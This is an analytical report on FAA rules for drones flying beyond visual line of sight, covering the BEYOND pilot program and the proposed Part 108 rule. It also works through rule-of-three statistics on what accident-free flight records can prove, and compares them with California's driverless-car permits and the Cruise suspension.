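Few of BEYOND's flights without observers had taken place by the date on the committee's report. Iris Automation had made its long flight near Reno only eight days earlier, and the Choctaw Nation and FedEx did not fly without observers until 2023. The committee could learn from the Integration Pilot Program, but it had to advise the FAA on replacing observers before BEYOND had tried many of the alternatives.

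The committee recommended that the FAA require detect-and-avoid equipment on BVLOS drones. It also proposed a major change to the right-of-way rules, giving aircraft that broadcast their position priority over those that do not, whether or not they have a pilot on board. A crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting would have to yield to a drone that was.

FAA officials told GAO that this recommendation did not account for the limitations of crewed aircraft that do not broadcast, which may be unable to give way. The FAA still proposed a version of it three years later, with exceptions.

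In the FAA Reauthorization Act of May 16, 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule and 16 months after publishing the proposal to finish it. The FAA missed the first deadline, in September 2024. An executive order in June 2025 set a new deadline of July 6, and the FAA published the proposal a month late, on August 7.

By then BEYOND's first phase was over, so the FAA had years of reports that the committee had lacked. BEYOND could have influenced the proposal, but the dates don't show that it did.

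### Permits and certificates

The proposal is more than 700 pages long, according to *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper. Its central idea is that companies would apply for a permit or a certificate, depending on the risk, and comply with standing requirements, instead of each having to justify an exception.

| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Lower-risk operations | Operations with more risk because of the drone's size, weight or speed, or the number of drones |
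| Where the company could fly | Population categories 1 to 3 | Also categories 4 and 5, the most densely populated |
| FAA review | Short enough for the agency to issue permits promptly | Thorough, with closer oversight afterwards |
| Main constraints | Limits on weight, fleet size and type of work | A formal safety management system and a training program |

A permit would cover package delivery with drones of up to 55 pounds and farm work with drones of up to 1,320 pounds (DLA Piper, 2025). It would also cover surveying, training and flight tests, among other uses. All flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from designated places with controlled access.

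The system centers on five population categories. Category 1 covers the least populated areas and category 5 the most densely populated, with stricter requirements at each step, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Even certificate holders could not fly over large open-air gatherings, such as concerts or sporting events.

This structure resembles the FAA's nationwide waivers of 2023, which allowed BVLOS flight in many places the agency had not examined, as long as they were away from busy airspace or dense populations. Part 108 would extend that approach to new operators and more crowded areas. The resemblance suggests that the FAA learned from the waivers, some of which went to BEYOND partners. But population density is also an obvious way to judge risk on the ground, and the agency was already considering it when it reviewed requests in the first pilot.

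Operators would still need the FAA's approval for each area. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, a company would submit the area's boundaries, the approximate number of flights a day, and the sites for takeoff, landing and loading. It would also have to show that it had radio coverage and a procedure for a lost link. This is much less work than preparing a separate safety case for every place, which was the main obstacle remaining after the first pilot. How much time this saves will depend on how closely the FAA examines each request.

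Part 108 would also move responsibility from individual pilots to companies. The person overseeing a flight would not need a pilot certificate. A company with an operating certificate would appoint an operations supervisor, who is responsible for safety and security, and flight coordinators, who watch the drones and intervene if necessary. The FAA would decide case by case how many drones a company could fly at once.

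Manufacturers would take on more of the burden of proof by developing and testing their drones against industry standards that the FAA accepts, setting operating limits and keeping the test data. The teams' experience may have helped the people writing those standards, but standards can also come from laboratory tests and engineering judgment, so the existence of a standard is not evidence that its numbers came from pilot flights.

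### Who gives way

Under Part 107, a drone gives way to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, it would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would generally have to give way to the drone. According to Ryan, crewed aircraft, even those that do not broadcast, would keep their priority near an airport or heliport when arriving or departing, in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), and over the most densely populated areas.

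The change would reduce what a drone has to detect. According to the FAA, drones would need technology that automatically detects and avoids "other cooperating aircraft", meaning those that broadcast their position. Outside the exceptions, a company could comply with a receiver for those signals and would not need a camera or radar to find aircraft that don't broadcast.

Part 108 would remove the observer from drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). In much of the country, it would rely on pilots of aircraft that don't broadcast their position, such as crop dusters, to avoid the drone. BEYOND provides little evidence on whether this would be safe, because nearly all of its recorded BVLOS flights had an observer.

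The pilot would also have trouble detecting a drone. The FAA generally bars drones from transmitting ADS-B signals, partly because so many transmitters could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. Part 108 drones would instead broadcast Remote ID, a shorter-range signal that identifies the drone. FAA officials told GAO that they had not designed Remote ID to help pilots detect drones. One researcher GAO interviewed had studied whether it could, and found that some beacons gave a pilot enough warning, while others that also met the FAA's standards reached only a fraction as far.

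The FAA plans to make it easier for crewed aircraft to broadcast their positions by defining requirements for a cheap, portable device that would work in a glider or an old airplane without an electrical system. Pilots who use the device could then keep priority over drones. Most of the people GAO interviewed supported such a device, though some pilots worry that the authorities could use the signals to track them or enforce noise rules.

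The FAA did run tests specifically for this rule. Its Technical Center tested portable ADS-B transmitters in May and June 2024. According to the department's report, which GAO received in August 2025, a device inside a cockpit loses signal strength depending on where the pilot mounts it, which way it faces and how the aircraft is built, and the losses can multiply when these problems occur together. A pilot could therefore switch on the device and wrongly believe that drones can detect the aircraft.

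The FAA had already written standards for a simpler beacon for aircraft exempt from carrying the normal equipment, but when GAO did its work, no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of development cost. Part 108 would give pilots a stronger reason to buy such a device, which may attract manufacturers. However, the new right-of-way rule would work poorly until enough pilots had one.

### What companies would have to report

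Part 108 would make regular reporting a general duty for BVLOS operators. The FAA summarizes the information it would receive:

- flight hours for each drone, with its make, model and registration number;
- unplanned or precautionary landings, and losses of control or communication;
- malfunctions that send a drone into an unauthorized area;
- failures of an automated data service, such as traffic management;
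- security breaches in which a company loses control of a drone, and unauthorized access to its facilities, networks or data;
- any operation that causes more than $500 of property damage.

Much of this closely matches BEYOND's monthly flight and anomaly reports, and here the program probably had an influence. The FAA had spent years working out which events operators could report and which questions its offices needed them to answer. After dropping most of the original forms, it had also learned how little data it was prepared to collect regularly.

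The new rule could fix one weakness of BEYOND's monthly totals, which do not separate night flights from day flights. Each company would have to keep a record of every flight, including its date, time, duration, path and altitude, and investigators could ask for those records.

However, companies would keep those details and routinely send the FAA much less. The agency's summary is not a complete list, but it does not mention reports of close encounters with crewed aircraft, which BEYOND operators have had to record since October 2024. If the final rule also leaves out these encounters, the FAA will have less evidence on its most disputed requirement just as BVLOS flights become more common.

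### Objections from both sides

VAI's *Part 108*, an article from the helicopter industry's main association, reports that the FAA received nearly 3,100 comments by the October 2025 deadline. The government's online record, which FAA (2025) reproduces, lists 1,025,014. That figure may count petition signatures, or it may be an error, since the FAA's own documents in the same file are numbered only up to 3130.

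Pilots' groups objected mainly to the new right of way. AOPA asked the FAA to keep giving priority to the less maneuverable aircraft and to require drones to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. It also wanted a revised proposal before any final rule. FLYING Magazine's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that the airline pilots' union ALPA and other groups shared AOPA's safety concerns. VAI submitted 19 pages of comments, which more than 100 of its members endorsed or resubmitted.

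Drone companies had a different complaint, because many already held waivers more generous than the proposed permits and could lose permission for flights they had been making safely. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, a trade publication article, notes that some of these waivers set no limit on geography or fleet size and allow flights in dense cities. The experts quoted there wanted the new rule to allow at least as much as the waivers. DLA Piper also reported complaints that the proposal had no path for existing waiver holders and did not allow manual control.

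This complaint is awkward for the FAA because the pilot programs were meant to turn successful exceptions into general rules. A general rule can reasonably be stricter than a waiver, since the FAA examined each waiver holder individually and many permit holders will have less experience. But a company with a good record under a waiver has already supplied the kind of evidence the FAA said it wanted. If the company has to fly less under Part 108, the FAA should be able to explain why that evidence was not enough.

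In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on the proposal. NBAA (2026), which represents business aviation, reported that the agency had received strong and conflicting views and wanted more detail on right of way and on ways to make aircraft electronically visible. The second period closed on February 11 (Ryan, *GAO Flags Gaps in Drone Airspace Safety*). The pilot programs had the least evidence to offer on right of way and electronic visibility, so it makes sense that the FAA needed more help from the public.

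### GAO's warning about detect and avoid

On February 4, 2026, during the second comment period, GAO published a report on how drones and crewed aircraft would detect each other in the longer term. The FAA wants all aircraft eventually to share their positions electronically, and in its planning documents it expects the first parts of such a system to be operating by about 2035. ADS-B receivers will not be enough, because drones cannot broadcast their own positions over ADS-B. In 2025, the FAA forecast more than a million commercial drones by the end of that year.

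GAO found that the FAA's roadmap sets aside 2024 to 2030 for work on drone detect and avoid but briefly describes only four milestones, all in 2025 and 2026. FAA officials said they had limited resources and had concentrated on writing the BVLOS rule and approving waivers. They had no long-term plan for direct communication between aircraft, a technology that drone companies consider critical, and said it was up to industry to decide what it needed.

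GAO recommended that the FAA set out who would do what, how much it would cost and when each technical step should be complete, and the department agreed. Such a plan matters for Part 108 because the proposed rule assigns duties based on who can detect whom, and the technology that would let everyone detect everyone else is still years away. The rule could work in the meantime, but it would have to allow for this gap, which the FAA has no detailed plan to close.

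### The wait for a final rule

The White House's regulatory office began reviewing the final rule on July 10, 2026. The FAA missed Congress's December 7 deadline, and *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still going on the next day. AUVSI, a drone industry association, called for immediate publication of Parts 108 and 146 and stressed that companies with waivers needed a way to move to the new system.

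The Transportation Department has resisted some of this pressure. A senior official said the department did not want to rush out a rule that favored established companies or committed the industry to one technology, according to FedScoop's *Beyond visual line-of-sight*. That is a real danger when much of the evidence comes from a few large operators. But the longer the rule takes, the longer the FAA will handle BVLOS requests through waivers and exemptions, a process that small companies are less able to afford than large ones.

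After the rule is published, the FAA will still have to accept technical standards, approve service suppliers and process applications. Industry officials told Aviation Week's *Waypoint* in November that the rule would be a starting point for flying on a commercial scale.

### How much BEYOND contributed

The U.S. Department of Transportation and its Inspector General give different accounts of how much BEYOND's data informed the rule, and timing may explain part of the difference. The Inspector General's audit criticized the FAA for not using comprehensive data in its rulemaking. It appeared less than six weeks before the proposed rule, when the FAA must have nearly finished writing the proposal. The criticism therefore applies more to the proposal than to the final rule, which the agency had almost another year to revise.

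The FAA may have used that year well. GAO had recommended that the agency establish a formal process for learning lessons from its drone programs, and now considers that recommendation implemented. The FAA had also promised the Inspector General better data checks by May 2026. But neither is evidence that anyone went back to BEYOND's flight records and changed a requirement.

The origins of the main provisions suggest that those records played a limited role. The right-of-way change follows the advisory committee's recommendation. The system for supervising traffic-management companies comes largely from North Texas, and the FAA tested portable transmitters separately. The FAA's proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), includes the UTM Pilot Program and a later UTM field test in its list of abbreviations, but not the Integration Pilot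 Program. This is weak evidence, because the list covers frequently used terms and BEYOND is not an abbreviation.

BEYOND most likely helped with the less disputed parts of the rule, such as procedures for lost links, the list of reportable events and the information an operator provides about its flying area. The FAA told the White House budget office that the program's flight reports were "not statistical in nature" but would help inform policy and standards. The phrase is partly routine, because agencies have to state whether they use statistical methods when they ask to collect information, but it fits how the FAA seems to have used the program.

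The decision to let drones fly without observers needed stronger evidence, but BEYOND could offer fewer than 763 recorded flights to support it. The FAA may have better data from exemption holders or its own studies. When it publishes the final rule, it will have to explain its reasons and respond to the main objections, including AOPA's demand that drones detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. If BEYOND's encounter records support the FAA's position, the agency should publish them in that explanation.

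## How much safety the flight records can show

A run of flights without an accident puts an upper limit on how risky each flight can be. The limit falls as the run gets longer, so a regulator needs only the number of flights to work out the most that a clean record could prove.

### Three divided by the number of flights

Suppose every flight carries the same risk *p* of an accident, and the outcome of one flight has no effect on another. Each flight then has a 1 − *p* chance of ending safely, and *n* flights all end safely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value left satisfies

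(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean flights, the risk per flight is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, meaning that repeated use of the method would set the limit too low no more than about one time in twenty. The true risk may be far below the limit.

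*DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), a manual for testing small drones indoors and underground, treats ten successful trials without a failure as evidence of a success rate of at least 85 percent, with 80 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the same trials would support a success rate of only at least 74 percent.

The FAA reported no injuries or property damage in more than 21,000 flights under the Integration Pilot Program. That puts the risk of such harm below about 1 in 7,000 per flight. At that risk, a company making 1,000 flights a day would hurt someone or damage something about once a week. The real risk was probably lower, but the record can't show how much lower. If the drones had caused harm at a rate of once every 30,000 flights, the program would still have had about an even chance of causing none.

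The table applies the rule to several sets of flights. The BEYOND rows are hypothetical, because the FAA has not said whether those flights were free of harm. The last column assumes an average flight of ten minutes.

| Flights | Number | Limit per flight | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration Pilot Program, all flights | 21,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 1,170 |
| Integration Pilot Program, package delivery | 15,129 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 840 |
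| BEYOND Phase 1, if none caused harm | 70,563 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| BEYOND without an observer, if none caused harm | 763 | 1 in 254 | 1 in 42 |
| Clean flights needed to show one in a million | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 167,000 |

The 1 in 254 figure matters most for Part 108. It is slightly too favorable, because the Inspector General counted fewer than 763 such flights.

BEYOND's teams averaged about 17,600 flights a year in Phase 1. At that rate, they would need 170 years to reach three million. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million flights. Large delivery companies can reach these totals sooner. Zipline and Wing have together made more than two million deliveries worldwide. If none had caused harm, the risk would be below about 1 in 670,000 per delivery, but only for the mix of countries, drones and rules under which they flew.

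### Comparison with an aviation target

Aviation authorities usually state safety targets per flight hour, so comparing the pilot program with those targets requires knowing how long its drones were in the air. The hospital deliveries in Raleigh took three minutes, while a 14-mile delivery or a power-line inspection takes much longer. If the average flight lasted ten minutes, which is a guess, the program's 21,000 flights add up to 3,500 hours.

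One suitable target is the goal the FAA and industry set for general aviation, which covers private flying and most other flying outside the airlines and the military. They aimed for no more than one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours by 2018. The pilot program's limit of 1 in 1,170 hours is about 86 times weaker. If the average flight lasted half an hour rather than ten minutes, the limit would be 1 in 3,500 hours, almost 30 times weaker than the goal. Matching the goal would take 300,000 accident-free hours, or 1.8 million ten-minute flights.

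The comparison is somewhat biased against the drones, because the pilot program's limit covers any injury or property damage, and the risk of a death must be lower. But most people who die in general aviation accidents were on board, whereas a drone endangers only people who never agreed to the flight. Many regulators would want a stricter target for those people, and showing that drones meet it would take still more flights.

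### Why the flights prove less than their number suggests

The rule of three assumes that flights are independent and equally risky. The drone flights met neither assumption, mostly in ways that make the drones look safer than they would be in wider use.

Two of BEYOND's eight lead participants made 95 percent of its BVLOS flights, leaving about 2,200 for the other six. Even if all of those 2,200 were harmless, they would show only that the six teams' risk was below about 1 in 730 per flight. Similarly, the 1,663 hospital flights in Raleigh, taken alone, show only that the risk on that route was below about 1 in 550. Pooling all the flights gives a tighter upper limit on the risk, but it requires assuming that flights at a hospital campus in North Carolina and along a power line in Kansas are equally dangerous.

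Flights that share software, weather or a route can also fail together, as Amazon's drones did in Pendleton and Tolleson. At the extreme, if all the pilot program's flights had come in batches of 16 (Zipline's daily number for Novant Health) and each batch had succeeded or failed as a group, there would have been only about 1,300 independent trials. The limit would be about 1 in 440 instead of 1 in 7,000. The real flights were less closely linked, so the right figure is somewhere in between.

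The choice of sites also lowers the risk estimate. Teams began where they could persuade the FAA that the risk was low, so the average risk on these flights is probably lower than a delivery company would face in a city where it had never flown.

Collision risk estimated from flights with observers is too low for flights without them, because observers can warn pilots about other aircraft. Observers have little effect on the estimated risk of mechanical failure, since they can't prevent it.

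Changes to the drones could push the estimate either way. Earlier flights make the current model look worse than it is if the manufacturer has since fixed a weakness, and better if an update has introduced a fault, as Amazon's did before the Pendleton crashes. A cautious analyst would count only the flights since the last important change, which leaves fewer flights and a higher limit. Amazon (2025) partly agrees, saying that each change in a product's design or use needs a matching change in how the company proves it safe.

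Errors in the records can also make the evidence for safety look stronger than it is, if an accident goes unreported, or weaker, if harmless flights go uncounted. If the operator whose flights the FAA mislabeled made 2,000 of them, all harmless, correcting the labels would improve the limit for flights without observers from 1 in 254 to about 1 in 920. Nobody outside the FAA can tell whether the true correction is that large.

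The limit can also be stated per completed delivery. A delivery usually takes two flights, because the drone has to return, so this limit is roughly 1 in 2,500, about twice the limit per flight.

More flights of the same kind would not solve most of these problems. A million more deliveries on the same routes, with the same observers, would provide very little evidence of how safe drones would be in a new city without observers.

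### What a few thousand flights can measure

Accidents are too rare for programs of this size to measure, but less serious events may be common enough. Suppose a drone loses its control link once in every 100 flights. In 21,000 flights, an analyst would expect about 210 lost links, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14 percent. In 763 flights, the analyst would expect about eight, which would be consistent with any true rate between roughly 1 in 220 and 1 in 50.

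The rate of lost links becomes useful when combined with the probabilities of the other steps that lead to harm. A lost link injures a person only if the drone's automatic response fails, the drone comes down, and somebody is underneath. Engineers can study the automatic response by cutting the link on purpose, and they can estimate the chance that somebody is underneath from the number of people below the route.

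Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an accident can show that a risk is very low without waiting for millions of flights. But the result covers only the chains of events that the analyst has thought of. It is also wrong if one cause can produce several steps at once, as when a storm disrupts the communications link and pushes the drone off course.

The same method suits detect-and-avoid systems. How much the flights reveal about collision risk depends on how many encounters with other aircraft they include. If one flight in 1,000 came close to a crewed aircraft, 21,000 flights would include about 21 encounters. Getting through all of them safely would show only that the system fails in fewer than about 13 percent of encounters. Testers can get much stronger evidence by staging encounters in which a crewed aircraft passes the drone at a safe vertical distance. If the system detects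 the aircraft in all 300 of 300 staged encounters, its miss rate in those conditions is below about 1 percent.

An agency would then need to know how often real encounters happen, which it could learn from the FAA's monthly flight reports. Together, the two numbers would be far more useful for judging the safety of flight without observers than a count of flights without collisions, provided the agency calculated them separately for aircraft that broadcast their position and those that don't.

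Finding unexpected hazards takes the least data. A single collision with a crane is enough to show that a morning check of a drone's route can miss a crane. By the rule of three, a hazard that turns up once in 1,000 flights has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 3,000. But a hazard that turns up once in 100,000 flights has only about a 19 percent chance of appearing in 21,000.

Regulators can reasonably use a handful of flights to learn what procedures a drone operation needs, but not as evidence that the collision rate is low. Kansas's team flew by day and night around the runways of Wichita's airport while air traffic control kept commercial flights running. The FAA learned which procedures the tower and the drone crew needed, and other airports could use the same procedures.

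### Tests designed in advance

The pilot programs collected whatever data their participants' missions produced. By contrast, in the durability and reliability testing that the FAA uses to approve some drone designs, the manufacturer has to agree beforehand on what to fly and what will count as a failure. The FAA says this process provides "basic assurance that the aircraft will operate as intended".

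FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) sets out the requirements for Amazon's MK27-2, the 89-pound delivery drone that preceded the MK30. The manufacturer must complete the test flights without any failure that leads to a loss of control, a departure from the permitted area, an emergency landing outside the recovery area, or a "loss of flight". "Loss of flight" covers any flight the drone can't finish as planned, including flights that end in a collision or a parachute landing in the wrong place. These events are much more common than injuries, so a test of reasonable length has some chance of detecting a drone that is prone to them.

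Several of the rules deal with problems that weaken the pilot programs' data. Once a drone starts the tests, the report must include all its flights, so the manufacturer can't leave out the bad ones. The tests must cover the worst combinations of weight, wind, temperature and other conditions. They must not require exceptional piloting skill, use ground equipment better than the minimum specification, or give the drone more maintenance than its manual prescribes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), an industry standard for planning these tests, also requires the manufacturer to use at least three drones and keep their design fixed throughout.

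The manufacturer also has to cause failures deliberately. Under the ASTM standard, testers cut the control link during takeoff, landing and the change to and from forward flight. They disable satellite navigation, switch off a motor and shut down the control station. If one pilot will fly several drones, testers trigger failures in at least three at once. In all these tests, a drone may abandon its mission, but it must stay under control and inside its area.

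Tests with deliberate failures show that a response can work, but a few repetitions can't show how reliably it does. The same is true of tests in extreme conditions, such as the three or more flights the standard requires at the highest and lowest temperatures. Three flights without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of failure per flight is below 63 percent. Most of the statistical evidence has to come from the long series of ordinary flights.

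The FAA sets the number of hours in that series separately for each project, in a document called a means of compliance, rather than in its criteria. It originally planned to require more demanding tests for drones that would fly over denser populations. This makes sense if the aim is to limit injuries on the ground. For example, a regulator might accept one injury per 100,000 flight hours. If a falling drone has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting someone, it may come down once in 1,000 hours, and 3,000 test hours without a crash would be enough to show that it doesn't crash more often than that. If the chance of hitting someone is 1 in 10, the manufacturer needs 30,000 hours.

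In the final criteria, the FAA replaced population density with the drone's whole operating environment. It explained that density can be misleading because a route through a crowded city may follow an empty greenway, while an industrial district with few residents can be full of workers during the day. The minimum hours are still lower for rural farm work than for package delivery in a city. The change was reasonable but made planning harder. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), a university study sponsored by the FAA, reports that the agency moved to a "reliability category" and that applicants struggled to write budgets and test plans as the requirements changed.

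The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA not to restart the count of flight hours automatically after a single failure if the manufacturer could find the cause and prove it had fixed the problem. Another commenter asked whether the tests were meant to meet a numerical safety objective. The FAA replied that it wanted a successful accumulation of flight hours and did not intend to require analysis. It had already said that no percentage of failures was acceptable.

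A rule of zero failures is simple to enforce, but a pass doesn't show how safe a drone is unless the number of hours is also public. A pass is also weaker evidence if the manufacturer can repeat the test. A drone that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has a 5 percent chance of flying 3,000 hours without a failure. If the manufacturer could try five times without changing anything, the chance of at least one pass would rise to 23 percent. Because every flight must be reported, the FAA would see the earlier failures.

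The tests leave the risk of midair collision largely to other approvals. Pilots' groups, including ALPA, wanted the FAA to require the MK27-2 to detect and avoid other aircraft. The agency made this optional, saying there were several ways to reduce the risk of collision, including limits on where the drone could fly. The tests only have to show that the pilot can reroute the drone around a hazard, which requires someone to know the hazard is there.

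Gathering evidence through designed tests also takes time. ASSURE's researchers followed several manufacturers for 23 months, and none finished the process in that time, though the initial estimate was 90 days. After two and a half years, as far as the researchers knew, only a few companies had reached the main flight tests. Reviewing a single document could take three months or more, and some applicants gave up. These delays came mostly from paperwork and changing guidance, so they are a poor argument against the tests themselves.

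### Why testing runs out

Computer scientists made the same calculation decades ago, when airliners began to depend on software. Aviation authorities generally want a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could demonstrate such a rate by testing. The rule of three would require three billion flight hours without such a failure, or a thousand aircraft flying nonstop for more than 340 years.

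Butler and Finelli also examined getting around the problem by having separate teams write several versions of the software and using the majority's output. If the versions failed independently, each would need only modest reliability. But different programmers can make the same mistake, and showing that they haven't would take about as much testing as the original problem required. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a drone safety case relies on a similar assumption of independence.

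Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if a system has run for some period without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is only about one half. By that reasoning, 763 harmless flights without observers would give about even odds that the next 763 would also be harmless.

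A less strict safety target takes less operating experience to verify, but it can still take years. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers in the United States. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

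High reliability is possible, since airliners achieve very low accident rates. But until a new system has flown enough to demonstrate such a rate, confidence in it has to come from something besides its test record.

### Starting from prior evidence

One answer comes from Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a probability based on existing evidence and updates it as results come in. Let *q* be the probability, before any flights, that a drone has no fault that could cause an accident. If it does have such a fault, let *f* be the risk of an accident on each flight. After *r* clean flights, the probability that the drone has no fault rises to

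*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)ʳ)

If careful design and inspection justify a 90 percent probability that a drone has no fault that would cause an accident once in 1,000 flights, 763 flights without an accident raise that probability to about 95 percent. From a starting probability of 50 percent, the same flights would raise it only to 68 percent. If the fault would cause an accident once in 100,000 flights, they would barely raise it from 90 percent.

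The advantage of this approach is that a drone without a fault will never have an accident caused by one, however often it flies. If there is a 95 percent chance that the drone has no fault, there is at least a 95 percent chance that it will never have such an accident. A test record alone cannot establish a minimum like this, because even a tiny risk on each flight will eventually lead to an accident.

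*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this argument to explain how authorities can certify an airliner. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand, too few to support a prediction about the type's whole lifetime. But only a few aircraft enter service at first, so the tests and the prior assurance need to justify confidence in only the first six months or so. Experience from that period then helps justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

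A clean flight record supports a small expansion better than a large one. For someone with no prior evidence who considered every level of risk equally likely, 763 flights without an accident would imply about a 91 percent chance of completing another 76 without one. The chance for another 7,630 would be about 9 percent. A program can therefore rely mainly on its record to justify expanding by a tenth, but not to justify expanding tenfold.

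Evidence from outside the flight records is weaker for drones than for airliners. Much of the confidence in an airliner's software comes from close examination of how engineers wrote and checked it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency suggested that the FAA require a structured development process for the MK27-2 drone's critical software. The FAA declined because it wanted to evaluate the drone as a whole through flight tests. This is a defensible way to keep costs down for a small aircraft with nobody on board, but it leaves less evidence for a high starting probability that the drone is safe, so more of the evidence has to come from flights.

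The argument also requires the drone to stay the same from one step to the next, or at least the company to show that an update has not introduced a new fault. Each step has to be similar enough to the one before it for the earlier experience to apply. Companies also have to report failures to the FAA reliably, because an unreported accident or near miss would count as a flight without incident and make the next expansion look safer than it is.

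Even if a program met all these conditions, prior evidence would not help with aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The argument works when there is good reason to believe that a system has no dangerous fault, but a drone that relies only on an ADS-B receiver is known to have one, because it can't detect these aircraft.

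## Driverless-car permits and the air-taxi pilot compared

Driverless cars have already made the change that drone companies want, from operating with a person watching who can step in to operating without one. Their record is much longer. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, while BEYOND recorded fewer than 763 BVLOS flights without an observer. The federal air-taxi pilot program, created in 2025, copies the drone programs' design and has hardly any record yet.

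### California's three stages

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) at each of three stages. It first tests with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over. It then tests without one, and finally applies for deployment, which means commercial use. To carry members of the public it also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission. At least 26 other states have less prescriptive rules, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*

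The DMV adopted new regulations on April 28, 2026. Automotive Fleet reports that a company must now prepare a structured safety case and complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones.

Driving 50,000 miles without a crash is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, it shows only that the crash rate is below about 60 per million miles. Human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary roads in four cities where Waymo operates, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. A car that crashed several times as often as a human driver could pass the mileage test with a little luck, so most of the argument that the car is safe has to come from the safety case.

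The stages do keep supervised and unsupervised driving apart, because a company needs a different permit for each. BEYOND had no such division.

California's older reporting system was less useful. Companies testing cars reported their mileage and disengagements, which are times when the automation gave up control or the safety driver took over. Journalists and investors often ranked companies by these figures, but a company could improve its figures by choosing easier streets. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the DMV never meant the reports to compare companies. The 2026 regulations require more, including reports of certain system failures. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Inside Global Tech).

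### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) narrowed that requirement, effective June 16, 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

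| Deadline | Crashes the company must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | A death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of expected damage, and cheaper ones if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |

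A company must report even an unverified allegation, such as one in a news story. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. It can request confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written narrative. NHTSA publishes the rest every month, whereas BEYOND's reports are confidential.

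The order's main gap is that it does not collect total mileage. NHTSA received fourteen comments when it asked to renew the order in 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it rejected proposals to add total mileage, near misses and independent checks of the reports, calling the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and saying it was not designed for comparing technologies. That is a fair description of the order's purpose, but it means the federal government collects crash counts for dozens of companies without the distances needed to calculate crash rates. For BEYOND, by contrast, the FAA has published flight totals but apparently no count of accidents.

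NHTSA had also proposed a voluntary program for evaluating automated vehicles and making their safety more transparent but withdrew the proposal in 2026, according to the law firm Crowell (2026).

### How Cruise lost its permits

On October 2, 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over.

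Cruise met with the California DMV the next day. In its order suspending the company's driverless testing, the DMV wrote that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover, which had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused some. Cruise disputed this and told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown officials the complete video several times at the meeting. The California Highway Patrol sided with the DMV.

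On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits immediately and indefinitely. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver (GM Authority, 2023), so it in effect went back to the first stage. The utilities commission then suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers (KQED).

California law lets the DMV suspend a permit when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety, so it could act within about three weeks without proving that Cruise's cars crashed too often. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars between 2021 and 2024 that were probably serious enough for a person to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023. Without Cruise's mileage, outsiders still cannot tell whether 41 is a high number.

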